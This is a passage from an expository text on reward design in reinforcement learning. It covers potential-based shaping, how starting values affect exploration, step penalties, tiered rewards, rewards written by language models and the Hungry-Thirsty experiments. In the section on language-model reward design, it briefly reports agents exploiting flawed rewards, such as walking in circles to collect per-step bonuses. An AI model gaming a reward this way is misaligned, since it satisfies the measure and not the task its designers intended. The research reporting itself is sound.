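The proof also requires a table of values and a fixed potential. A learner sets its starting values only once, so they cannot reproduce a potential that changes later. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related methods, and advises designers with discrete states to set the starting values directly. With continuous states, shaping may still have an advantage over setting starting values, because a designer can choose a potential that the learner's approximation of the values could not represent.

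In tabular Q-learning, a fixed potential acts as a starting guess for the Q-values. Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, Q-learning converges to Q* from any starting table, so the guess affects only how long convergence takes.

### A bad guess in the corridor

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives cell 1 a potential of 1, and every other cell and the goal 0. The shaping reward is then −1 for leaving cell 1 and only −0.1 for bumping into its wall. "Always right" is still optimal, because walking to the goal returns 0.729 − 1 = −0.271, while bumping forever returns −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1.

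A greedy learner may never find that out. With a step size of 1, it behaves like a learner without shaping whose two entries for cell 1 start at 1. Its first move right lowers the entry for that move to 0, because cell 2 has a value of 0. If it steps back into cell 1 before reaching the goal, it bumps into the wall forever, because each bump multiplies the entry for going left by 0.9 and so never brings it down to 0.

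Adding random actions gets the learner out, and it eventually learns to go right, but it has wasted time in the corner.

A guess that is too low everywhere can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when the starting values are below the optimal ones, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to reach the goal. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial. The learner lowers its estimate for an action that turns out worse than expected, so untried actions then look better and it works through the alternatives systematically.

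### Twenty correct moves in a row

A longer task shows how much time a good guess can save. In a row of 20 cells, moving right takes the agent forward one cell, and moving left returns it to the first cell. The only reward is 1, for reaching a terminal goal after the last cell. As in the corridor, the best policy is to move right in every cell.

If all entries start at zero, a greedy learner that breaks ties at random chooses left and right with equal probability until it first reaches the goal. It needs 20 right moves in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 steps on average.

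When the potential is V*, with 0 at the goal, both entries in each cell start, in Wiewiora's terms, at the cell's optimal value. Moving right leaves the entry for right unchanged. Moving left lowers the entry for left below it, so the greedy learner never repeats the mistake in that cell. A mistake in cell i takes one move, plus i − 1 more to get back. Even if the learner makes all 20 possible mistakes, it reaches the goal in at most 230 steps.

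With 40 cells, the learner needs about 2.2 trillion steps without shaping and at most 860 with the perfect potential. At 1,000 steps per second, a simulator would take about 70 years to run the unshaped case. Having a correct goal reward does not help this learner, which cannot reach the optimum in practice.

This is a good argument for changing how the learner searches, but shaping is only one way to do that. Starting all entries at 1, for example, makes them all too high, which avoids the exponential search without any knowledge of the route. The perfect potential is also an extreme case, and in practice designers have only rough ones. They still benefit from the plain goal reward because it defines the task that potential-based shaping preserves, so an error in the potential slows learning but doesn't change the task.

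### Measures of the saving

Laud and DeJong explain the saving by the "reward horizon", the number of decisions an agent must make before it can reliably tell from the rewards whether the first decision was right. More precisely, solving the task for only that many steps must identify the best first action, with at most a chosen probability of error. The differences in return between policies over those steps must also be large enough for the agent to detect despite random variation.

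One algorithm is given the horizon H. In each new state, it tries all the policies of length H, keeps the best first action and moves on. In a deterministic task with two actions, it compares 2^H sequences, which is 2 when H is 1, 32 when H is 5 and over a million when H is 20. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and also depends on the size of the "critical region", the states the optimal policy is likely to visit, but not on the total number of states. The agent can ignore the rest of a large environment if it gets good feedback along the right path.

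They then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward that had worked well in earlier research, but delayed it to lengthen the reward horizon. One learner received the shaping reward after every action, others received its average every 5 or 15 actions, and another received no shaping reward.

| Shaping reward | Episodes until the average walk reached 11 metres |
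|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Each curve was the average of ten experiments. Shaping after every action made learning five times as fast as no shaping, which is a large saving but far from exponential. The bound describes Laud and DeJong's algorithm, and Q-learning doesn't search through every sequence. The experiment measured only learning speed, so it doesn't show that the shaping reward left the best gait unchanged.

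In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how a rough guess at V* can reduce the number of states an agent needs to explore. They start with UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Without a guess at V*, the algorithm must allow that any unexplored state could yield the maximum reward on every remaining step.

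The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value V*(s) of each state, and a factor β of at least 1, such that V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonuses by the guess and caps its value estimates at βṼ(s). Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the largest reward per step is 1. The original algorithm might value an unexplored passage at almost 100. If the guess for the passage is 2 and β is 1.5, the cap is 3, and an agent that already has a route worth 5 can skip the passage.

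Gupta and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with the optimal policy. They bound regret by the sum of two terms. The first grows with log T, and its size depends on the environment and the quality of the guess. The second is the usual UCBVI bound, which grows with √T, but it counts only the states the agent cannot rule out using the guess. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good guess lets it rule out the half that doesn't contain the goal.

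Gupta and colleagues' algorithm doesn't add the guess to the reward as a potential, so the bound doesn't apply directly to the 1999 method. Unlike a potential, the guess also has to keep the cap from falling below the true value of the best route, or the agent could reject that route permanently. They describe a way to learn a suitable β during training.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure that also takes random exploration into account. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to identify the best next action if it estimates the value of what comes after those steps by acting at random. It is short when the action that is best when followed by random play is also best when followed by optimal play, and a few random trials are enough to identify that action.

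In the row of 20 cells, 19 moves remain after the first move right. Random play makes all 19 without a mistake once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 attempts on average, so looking ahead one step would require a very large number of trials. With V* as the potential, the next reward alone is enough to choose the best move, as in the corridor.

### A humanoid robot with little to gain

Most evidence that potential-based shaping speeds learning comes from grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The policy controlled ten leg joints using 38 measurements, such as joint angles and body speed. All three versions of the reward included a baseline that rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed and penalised wasteful or dangerous movements. One version used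 only this baseline. Another added direct bonuses for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-placed joints. The third added the same three quantities as potentials.

All three versions learned to run within 1,000 training iterations. The version with potentials learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher baseline return. Its ten runs were more consistent, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for the direct bonuses and 2.025 for the baseline alone. It was also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10, larger direct bonuses made the robot run worse in order to collect them, while the version with potentials was far less sensitive to the weight.

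The small gain in speed is unsurprising because the baseline reward already gave the robot feedback on its speed at every step. The robot therefore did not have to search long for a first success, and shaping had no such search to shorten.

The experiment doesn't follow the theorem exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for shaping while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 for learning. We can write this as

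Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct bonus with 1% of the potential's weight. For body height, the direct version used a weight of 2 and the potential version a weight of 1, so the leftover bonus was 1/200 the size of the direct one. The robots' behaviour fits this difference. Their average height was 0.596 metres with the direct bonus, almost exactly the designer's target. It was 0.639 metres with the potential, so the target influenced their posture much less.

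Robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Exact potential-based shaping can't make a different gait optimal, so the baseline runs had probably settled on a gait that was suboptimal for their reward. The leftover bonus may also have helped. In either case, the potentials affected which policy the robot had learned by the end of training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

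### Potentials from pictures

Designers of robot tasks often have no formula like the Manhattan distance. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) obtain the potential from a vision-language model, a program that processes images and text together. They give the model a short description of the goal and two pictures of the robot at work, and ask which picture is closer to the goal. They train a neural network on many such answers to score each picture. The potential is this score converted to a number between 0 and 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is 0. The upper limit keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive, since shaping subtracts at most 0.9 from the original reward of 1.

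They tested the method on simulated robot arms with tasks such as opening a door, pressing a button or switching on a light. The sparse reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Many runs with this reward alone never reached the goal by chance, so they received no reward throughout training. Runs that did reach it then quickly approached the optimal policy. The reward was correct in both cases, so the difference came from luck in exploration.

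The vision-language models were small and often wrong. Always choosing the same one of the two pictures would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Learning with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Switch on light | 60.4% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster than a reward designed by hand |
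| Open window | 54.7% | Faster than the sparse reward |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly faster than the sparse reward |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster than the sparse reward |

Each comparison used five training runs per method, so the slight improvements in the last two tasks are weak evidence. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the score directly to the sparse reward. This worked about as well as the potential on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light tasks, where the errors gave the robot the wrong incentives.

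Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door task 20 times at each setting. When most answers were wrong, the potential drew the robot away from the goal, and early learning was slower than with the sparse reward. But even with every answer wrong, the robot learned the task, and by the end it did better than robots without shaping. They suggest that the misleading potential made the robot explore more. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests a similar explanation, since a potential above zero everywhere corresponds to higher starting values. However, his proof doesn't cover neural networks or a potential that changes during training.

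### Potentials from text

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) get the potential from a language model, which divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one. They treat whether the optimal policy stays the same and whether the agent learns faster as separate questions, and claim to answer only the first. When they tested the planning on 20 grid tasks, the model's plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals and contained an average of 5.3 unnecessary ones. Potential-based shaping is a sensible way to use such unreliable advice, because errors in the potential don't change which policy is optimal.

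A row of three states was used to check that adding potentials can't change the best policy. Moving forward twice reaches the end and gives a reward of 1, while the other action gives −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, moving forward from the start is worth 0.9. Moving forward remained the best policy with all four potentials tested, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward.

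In the check, however, the terminal state keeps its potential instead of having it set to 0. With a potential of 1 in every state, Hounwanou and colleagues report a value of 0.71 at the start state. With a terminal potential of 0, the value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted terminal potential, 0.9² × 1. This did no harm with the potentials they tried, but a low enough terminal potential would make never finishing the best policy, as a low goal potential did in the corridor.

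## Random rewards in a small grid, and why correct ones differ in learning speed

A designer can replace the original reward with a different correct one instead of shaping it. Sowerby and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by drawing rewards at random.

The experiment used the small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a goal and a lava cell. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The target policy was fixed, with one action per cell. Of about 10,000,000 reward functions that gave each cell a random number between −1 and 1, about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal.

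Sowerby and colleagues then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with the correct reward functions. They counted the steps at which the action with the largest Q-value was the target action. Comparing earned reward would have been misleading, because a reward function with higher values everywhere yields more reward without improving learning. The counts varied widely, although all these reward functions eventually lead to the same policy.

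### Two measures of an easy reward

The two measures are the action gap and the subjective discount. The learner always uses the environment's discount factor γ, but the designer can consider a lower one. The subjective discount of a reward is the lowest value γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ to γ. If it is low, an agent that cared little about the distant future would still choose correctly. Among the random rewards, those with low subjective discounts reliably gave fast learning, though subjective discount and learning speed were not perfectly correlated.

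The measure needs a minimum gap to be useful. In the four-cell corridor, the goal reward makes "always right" optimal at every discount factor γ above 0, but the gap is tiny when γ is small. Sowerby and colleagues therefore require a gap of at least 0.01. With this minimum, the subjective discount is about 0.24 for the goal reward, about 0.32 for the step penalty, and 0 for the left-move penalty. In corridors of seven or more cells, the step penalty has a lower subjective discount than the goal reward.

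### A linear program for fast rewards

Random search is an inefficient way to find good rewards, so Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program. They describe each state by features, which in the grid are ordinary cell, goal and lava. The program computes one reward R(i) for each feature i.

Let x(s, i) be the value of feature i in state s, and π⁺ the target policy. The discounted amount of feature i that an agent expects to meet from s under the target policy is

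D(s, i) = x(s, i) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π⁺(s)) · D(s′, i), summed over all s′

D_a(s, i) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the target policy afterwards. The value of the target policy is then the sum of D(s, i) · R(i) over the features, which is linear in the unknown rewards. D̃ and D̃_a are the same quantities calculated with a chosen subjective discount γ̃ in place of γ. The program chooses the rewards R(i) and a number δ to

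maximise δ, subject to

Σ D(s, i) · R(i) ≥ Σ D_a(s, i) · R(i) + δ

Σ D̃(s, i) · R(i) ≥ Σ D̃_a(s, i) · R(i) + δ

−1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. The sums run over the features. If δ is positive, the target action beats every other action by at least δ at both discount factors. Ng and Russell's program for inverse reinforcement learning maximised the sum of the gaps over all states, whereas this one maximises the smallest gap.

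Random search in the grid found a best subjective discount of around 0.55, and the linear program lowered it to almost zero. The linear program's reward was −0.0223 for an ordinary cell, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in the textbook. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning preferred the target action an average of 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the textbook's, across 100 runs. The new reward therefore led to 29% fewer wrong preferences, a useful but modest gain over a handwritten one.

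When Sowerby and colleagues ran the program for a range of subjective discounts γ̃, Q-learning did best at an intermediate value rather than the lowest. They suggest that a moderately short horizon acts as regularisation, which keeps the learner from fitting noise in its early estimates. The gap also tends towards zero as the program lowers the subjective discount, which is why they added the minimum of 0.01.

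### Six rewards for a chain of 60 states

Sowerby and colleagues next compared rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, moves left or right without slipping, and should reach the goal at the right end.

| Reward | Values | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | None |
| Step penalty | 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9249 |
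| Combination | 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 |
| Equal subgoals | 1 at the goal, −0.7 at every third state, −1 elsewhere | 0.9510 |
| Rising subgoals | As above, but with subgoal rewards that increase towards the goal | 0.8232 |
| Dense reward | A separate value for every state | 0.2128 |

The combination's smallest gap is 0.0509, the sum of the gaps for the goal reward (0.0024) and the step penalty (0.0485). A higher goal reward and a larger step penalty both widen the gap, so the linear program sets each to its limit, which produces the combination.

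For the step penalty, the gap at the start is γ⁵⁹, which falls to 0.01 at γ = 0.925. For the goal reward, the gap is γ⁵⁹(1 − γ), which never exceeds about 0.006, so the goal reward has no subjective discount under the 0.01 requirement. In the experiment, the step penalty and the combination both led to faster learning than the goal reward.

Rewarding subgoals did not always help. With a subgoal at every third state and the same reward for each, Q-learning was slower than with the combination, which rewards no subgoals. The bonus was small, −0.7 instead of −1, because a larger one could make looping the best policy, as happened with the bicycle. An agent that steps back and forth beside a subgoal visits it every second step, while an agent walking to the goal visits a subgoal only every third step. If the subgoals are states 3, 6 and so on up to 57, and the goal is state 60, looping at state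 3 becomes the best policy once the subgoal reward exceeds about −0.69. A reward of −0.7 is therefore only just correct, and its smallest gap is about 0.004.

Learning was much faster with the rising subgoal rewards from the linear program. The increase offsets the discount and makes moving on to the next subgoal better than returning to the last one.

The dense reward from the linear program follows a jagged line, which lets it rise steeply from one state to the next repeatedly while staying between −1 and 1. Every value before the goal is negative, so the agent has no reason to stay in those states. Agents learned much more slowly with another dense reward, which Sowerby and colleagues had selected for an action gap near 0, so feedback in every state does not guarantee fast learning.

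### Why a step penalty makes the agent explore

Researchers knew the advantage of the step penalty long before these experiments. Whitehead (1991) found in *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning* that the search time of Q-learning without prior knowledge can grow exponentially with the depth of the state space. He proposed remedying this with extra sources of feedback and experience. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change in how the designer represents or initialises the task is enough to solve the problem.

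In deterministic tasks with a goal and a Q-table that starts at zero, an agent given the goal reward wanders at random until it first reaches the goal, and the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the step penalty, on the order of |A||S|² steps are enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This is because an action's value falls below zero once the agent tries it, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried.

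This bound comes from adding up the entries in the table. Suppose there is no discounting, the step size is 1 and the agent always takes an action with the largest entry. Let U(s) be the largest entry in state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the entry for that move changes from U(s) to −1 + U(s′). The U terms cancel in a telescoping sum, so when the agent reaches the goal after t steps, the entries add up to −t. No entry can fall below its optimal value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal after taking that action and is therefore at least −|S|. The table has |A||S| entries, so t is at most |A||S|². Moves that leave the agent in the same place complicate the sum and can at most double the bound.

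In the row of 20 cells where a left move returns the agent to the start, the same count shows that the agent first reaches the goal within 651 steps. A greedy learner starting from zero took 2,097,150 steps on average under the goal reward.

The 60-state chain is a milder case, because a wrong move sets the learner back only one cell. A random walk from the left end reaches the goal after 3,540 steps on average. Under the step penalty, a greedy learner with a step size of 1 that breaks every tie by going left reaches it in 177 steps. The chain experiment therefore confirms that the step penalty speeds up learning, but it cannot test the claim about exponential time.

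*Exploration with and without a Map*, a workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons (1993), describes an environment that can be slow to search for any method that doesn't know in advance what the actions do. The environment is a row of n states in which each state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions before the forward one and needs (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 35,990 when n is 60. Q-learning with the step penalty also needs on the order of n³ steps at worst, so no method without that knowledge can improve on its worst case over all environments by more than a constant factor.

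In some environments, however, an agent that remembers a map needs far fewer steps. Koenig and Simmons give an example with 101 states where Q-learning can take 62,475 steps or more, while a version with the same reward that uses a map to return to unexplored actions takes at most 3,974.

### The same task with different starting values

In the corridor, multiplying the goal reward by 9 and adding shaping with a potential of 10 in every cell produced the step penalty. The same works for any γ below 1. With a factor m and a potential k in every non-terminal state, the reward becomes

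γk − k = −(1 − γ)k for a move between non-terminal states

m − k for the move into the goal

Both should equal −1. The upper line gives k = 1/(1 − γ), and the lower one then gives m = k − 1 = γ/(1 − γ). The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment with a goal of this kind.

In the 60-state chain, the factor is 1/(1 − γ), or 20. Sowerby and colleagues attach the reward to the goal state, so the agent collects it one step after moving there, which multiplies its value by γ. The factor must be 1/γ times as large to compensate, and the gaps of 0.0485 and 0.0024 have the predicted ratio.

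By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with a constant potential has the same effect as raising every starting value by that constant. So in the corridor, a learner with the step penalty and a table of zeros behaves like one with nine times the goal reward and starting values of 10. Dividing everything by nine gives a learner with the plain goal reward and starting values of 10/9. If this learner and the step-penalty learner have the same experiences, each entry in the step-penalty table is nine times the matching entry in the goal-reward table, minus 10. Greedy and ε-greedy learners then choose the same actions. Learners that use Boltzmann choice would also need a different temperature, because their choices depend on the size of the differences between values.

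No state in the corridor is worth more than 1 under the goal reward, so a starting value of 10/9 is too high for every state. The step penalty contains no information about the route, but it speeds up learning because it gives the learner the same optimistic start.

The larger gap does not cause the faster learning. Multiplying the chain's goal reward by 20 raises its gap to that of the step penalty, but scaling leaves a table of zeros unchanged, so a greedy learner wanders exactly as before. The gap may still matter for rewards that differ by more than scaling and shaping, such as the two dense rewards. But an experiment that uses only one set of starting values can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of those values.

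Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, varied the starting values directly. If every ordinary step earns r, an agent that never reaches the goal collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Call this Q∞. The first time the learner updates an entry that started at Qᵢ, and the next state is also new, the entry becomes

Qᵢ + α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Qᵢ)

When Qᵢ is above Q∞, the values of tried actions fall below those of untried ones, so the agent explores systematically. When the two are equal, the agent walks at random. When Qᵢ is below Q∞, the values of tried actions rise, so the agent keeps repeating them. If Qᵢ is zero, the agent walks at random under the goal reward, where Q∞ is also 0, and explores systematically under the step penalty, where Q∞ is −10 at γ = 0.9.

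In a test in a 20-by-20 maze with a goal reward of 1, agents with starting values above zero reached the goal sooner in the first trials. In later trials they took more steps than an agent that started from zero, because they kept exploring. Agents with starting values below zero took so long to reach the goal that their runs were left out. All the agents had the same reward, so the differences came from the starting values alone.

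In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) also treat penalising actions and changing the initial values as alternative ways to make the search tractable. A designer who wants to keep the goal reward can therefore get the learning speed of a step penalty by filling the table with high initial values.

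### Rewards arranged in tiers

The linear program requires the transition probabilities and the target policy, and a designer who has both has little need for a learner. Zhou and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing rewards that requires neither. In the three-level version of their rule, the goal reward must be higher than the return from wandering forever, and the obstacle reward must be lower.

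They prove that this rule respects a preference order over policies. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict difference at some step. The order is partial because if one policy reaches the goal more often than another but also hits obstacles more often, neither dominates. A policy that no other policy dominates is called Pareto-optimal.

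The proof asks what happens to the return when a run ends one step later. If the run ends at the goal after t steps, a delay of one step changes the return by

γ^t · (r_background − (1 − γ) · r_goal)

The rule makes this negative, so reaching the goal sooner is always better. For a run that ends at an obstacle, the same formula with r_obstacle is positive, so hitting the obstacle later is better. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore have a higher return, which is impossible.

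For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues divide the states into more tiers. They require each tier's reward to be less than the next tier's reward divided by 1 − γ, and no reward to be above 0. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the rewards for six tiers, from lowest to highest, could be −1,111.1, −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. A single step in one tier is then worse than staying forever in the tier above it, so the best policy moves up the tiers as fast as it can and avoids moving back down.

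This is also a risk, because the guarantee applies to the tiers and not to the final goal. Suppose a designer assigns tiers in a maze by distance to the goal, and a dead end lies in the tier worth −0.1. Staying there forever gives a total return of −1. The way out passes through the tier worth −1.1, so the best policy never leaves, even if the goal is a few steps beyond. Potential-based shaping with the same tiers would not have this effect.

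Zhou and colleagues tested the tiers on the flag-collecting grid from 1999, with one tier for each number of flags. Agents learned faster with the tiered reward than with a penalty of −1 per step and +1 at the goal. They also used the tiers as a potential to shape that penalty. When values started at zero, learning with the shaped penalty was orders of magnitude slower than with the penalty alone. With a potential of −1,111.1, for example, every step that collects no flag earns a shaping reward of about 111, so the agent comes to prefer actions it has already tried. In Wiewiora's terms, the shaped learner starts from values of about −1,111, although no state is worth less than −10 under the penalty. When they started every learner at 100,000, the shaped version explored properly too, but the tiered reward was still faster.

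They also trained neural networks on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and the tiered reward again did best overall. Its exponential growth caused a problem, though, because they had to rescale the rewards to between −1 and 0 to keep training stable. This squeezed the upper tiers so close to zero that the networks could barely distinguish them. In the four-room task, five tiers worked better than seven or nine.

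### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on MiniGrid tasks in which the agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a short program that added intermediate rewards. In the refined version, the agent trained briefly with the program, and the model revised the program up to three times using the results and a list of common faults. Each figure below is the average success rate at the end of training over ten runs.

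| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room with key and door | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Larger room with key and door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Corridor with key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the larger room and the corridor, the sparse reward almost always failed because the agents rarely reached the goal. Training for 50% more episodes raised the success rates to only 4.7% and 12.9%, respectively. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which Wang and colleagues tried at three strengths, the success rate in the larger room stayed below 1%. The sparse reward did best in the last two tasks, but the results with lava varied so much between runs that its small lead over the human-written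 reward is weak evidence of a real difference.

The extra rewards were not potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to keep the same optimal policy. One program for the larger room gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps earn as much as the largest possible reward for finishing, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this fault "reward flooding". Other programs used the wrong numbers for actions or used information the environment did not provide.

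To find out whether the program or chance in training mattered more, they trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random seeds. In the larger room, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, and chance in training accounted for very little. The plausible range for the program's share was wide, from 66% to 100%.

The refined version also had the list of common faults, so the large gains from refinement may not have come from the revisions. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with the same list and a full description of the environment in both versions, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first attempts improved considerably, reaching 79.2%, 91.1% and 99.5% in the larger room. Refinement raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant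 after correction for multiple tests.

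## The Hungry-Thirsty task, where agents fall short of the optimum

A correct reward makes the intended policy the best one, but a learner may never reach that policy, either because training ends too soon or because the agent cannot plan far enough ahead. The agent then follows a worse policy, and a theorem about optimal policies is little help in predicting which one. Designers therefore have a reason to judge a reward by how well a particular learner performs with it.

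### A small penalty for thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. The true measure of success, which they call fitness, is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't directly add to it.

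The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and lived for 75,000 steps. Fitness counts from the first step, so an agent that learns slowly loses food it can't make up later. The experiment didn't vary lifespan, so it doesn't show how much more a different reward helps short-lived agents than long-lived ones.

Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards, each of which gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

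| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Rewards that copied fitness directly, with a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest a partial explanation that doesn't involve water, which is that the agent explored less because its near-zero starting values could not be optimistic without negative rewards. A step penalty fixes the same problem in a corridor.

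They therefore also tested rewards with any two values, one for hungry states and one for the rest. Many rewards that also depended on thirst still did better than the best of these, and all the rewards that did better penalised being thirsty while hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row, and fitness was quite sensitive to its size. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

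In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define the optimal reward for an agent as the one that gives it the highest average fitness when it learns in environments drawn from a given set. The candidates include the fitness-based reward, so the optimal reward never does worse than that reward on average. Different agents may have different optimal rewards, whereas whether a reward is correct depends only on the environment and the intended policy.

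The second task replaces the food and water with two boxes that hold food when closed. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so agents learned to open boxes before there was anything in them. They could eat as soon as the food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

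Finding such rewards takes a lot of computation. Running each of the 3,240 rewards for a single life takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lives. That much computation makes sense if many agents will use the result, as in evolution, but not if a designer wants to train one agent. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead presents a method that improves the reward during the agent's own life.

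### A bird that cannot see the worm

Given enough exploration and suitable step sizes, a Q-learner in the Hungry-Thirsty grid would eventually find the best policy even without the thirst penalty. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied agents' limits that more training doesn't remove.

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird learns what its moves do and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, every plan returns 0, and the bird moves at random.

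Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. The bonus encourages the bird to take actions it hasn't taken recently. They then searched for the best weights for worms and the bonus at each planning depth.

The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan. It also made no difference at depth 8 or more, where the plain reward already leads to optimal behaviour because the worm is never more than eight steps away. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

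In the second experiment the bird could plan without a practical limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Plain reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random moves | 0.0060 |
| Plain reward plus bonus, best weights | 0.0745 |
| Plain reward, with a memory of where the worm might be | 0.1153 |

With the plain reward, the bird did far worse than chance. The theorem that one fixed action per state is enough assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and this bird doesn't. The bonus, weighted almost seven times as heavily as a worm, made up for much of the missing memory. Giving the bird that memory worked even better, and the designer's reward was then enough. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward other than the designer's.

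### Thirty experts design a reward

Designers usually try one reward, watch the agent, and adjust the reward. They seldom search over thousands. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

To observe the process, the researchers gave a version of the Hungry-Thirsty task to 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning at four US research universities. More than half were PhD students. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and success was again the number of steps without hunger. In a one-hour session, participants chose the four numbers in the reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. They had to think aloud and train at least three agents, then submit their best combination five minutes before the end. They received $40,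 and the ten with the best agents were to receive another $10.

The corners with food and water changed with each new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement. The first 12 participants struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise specifies this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

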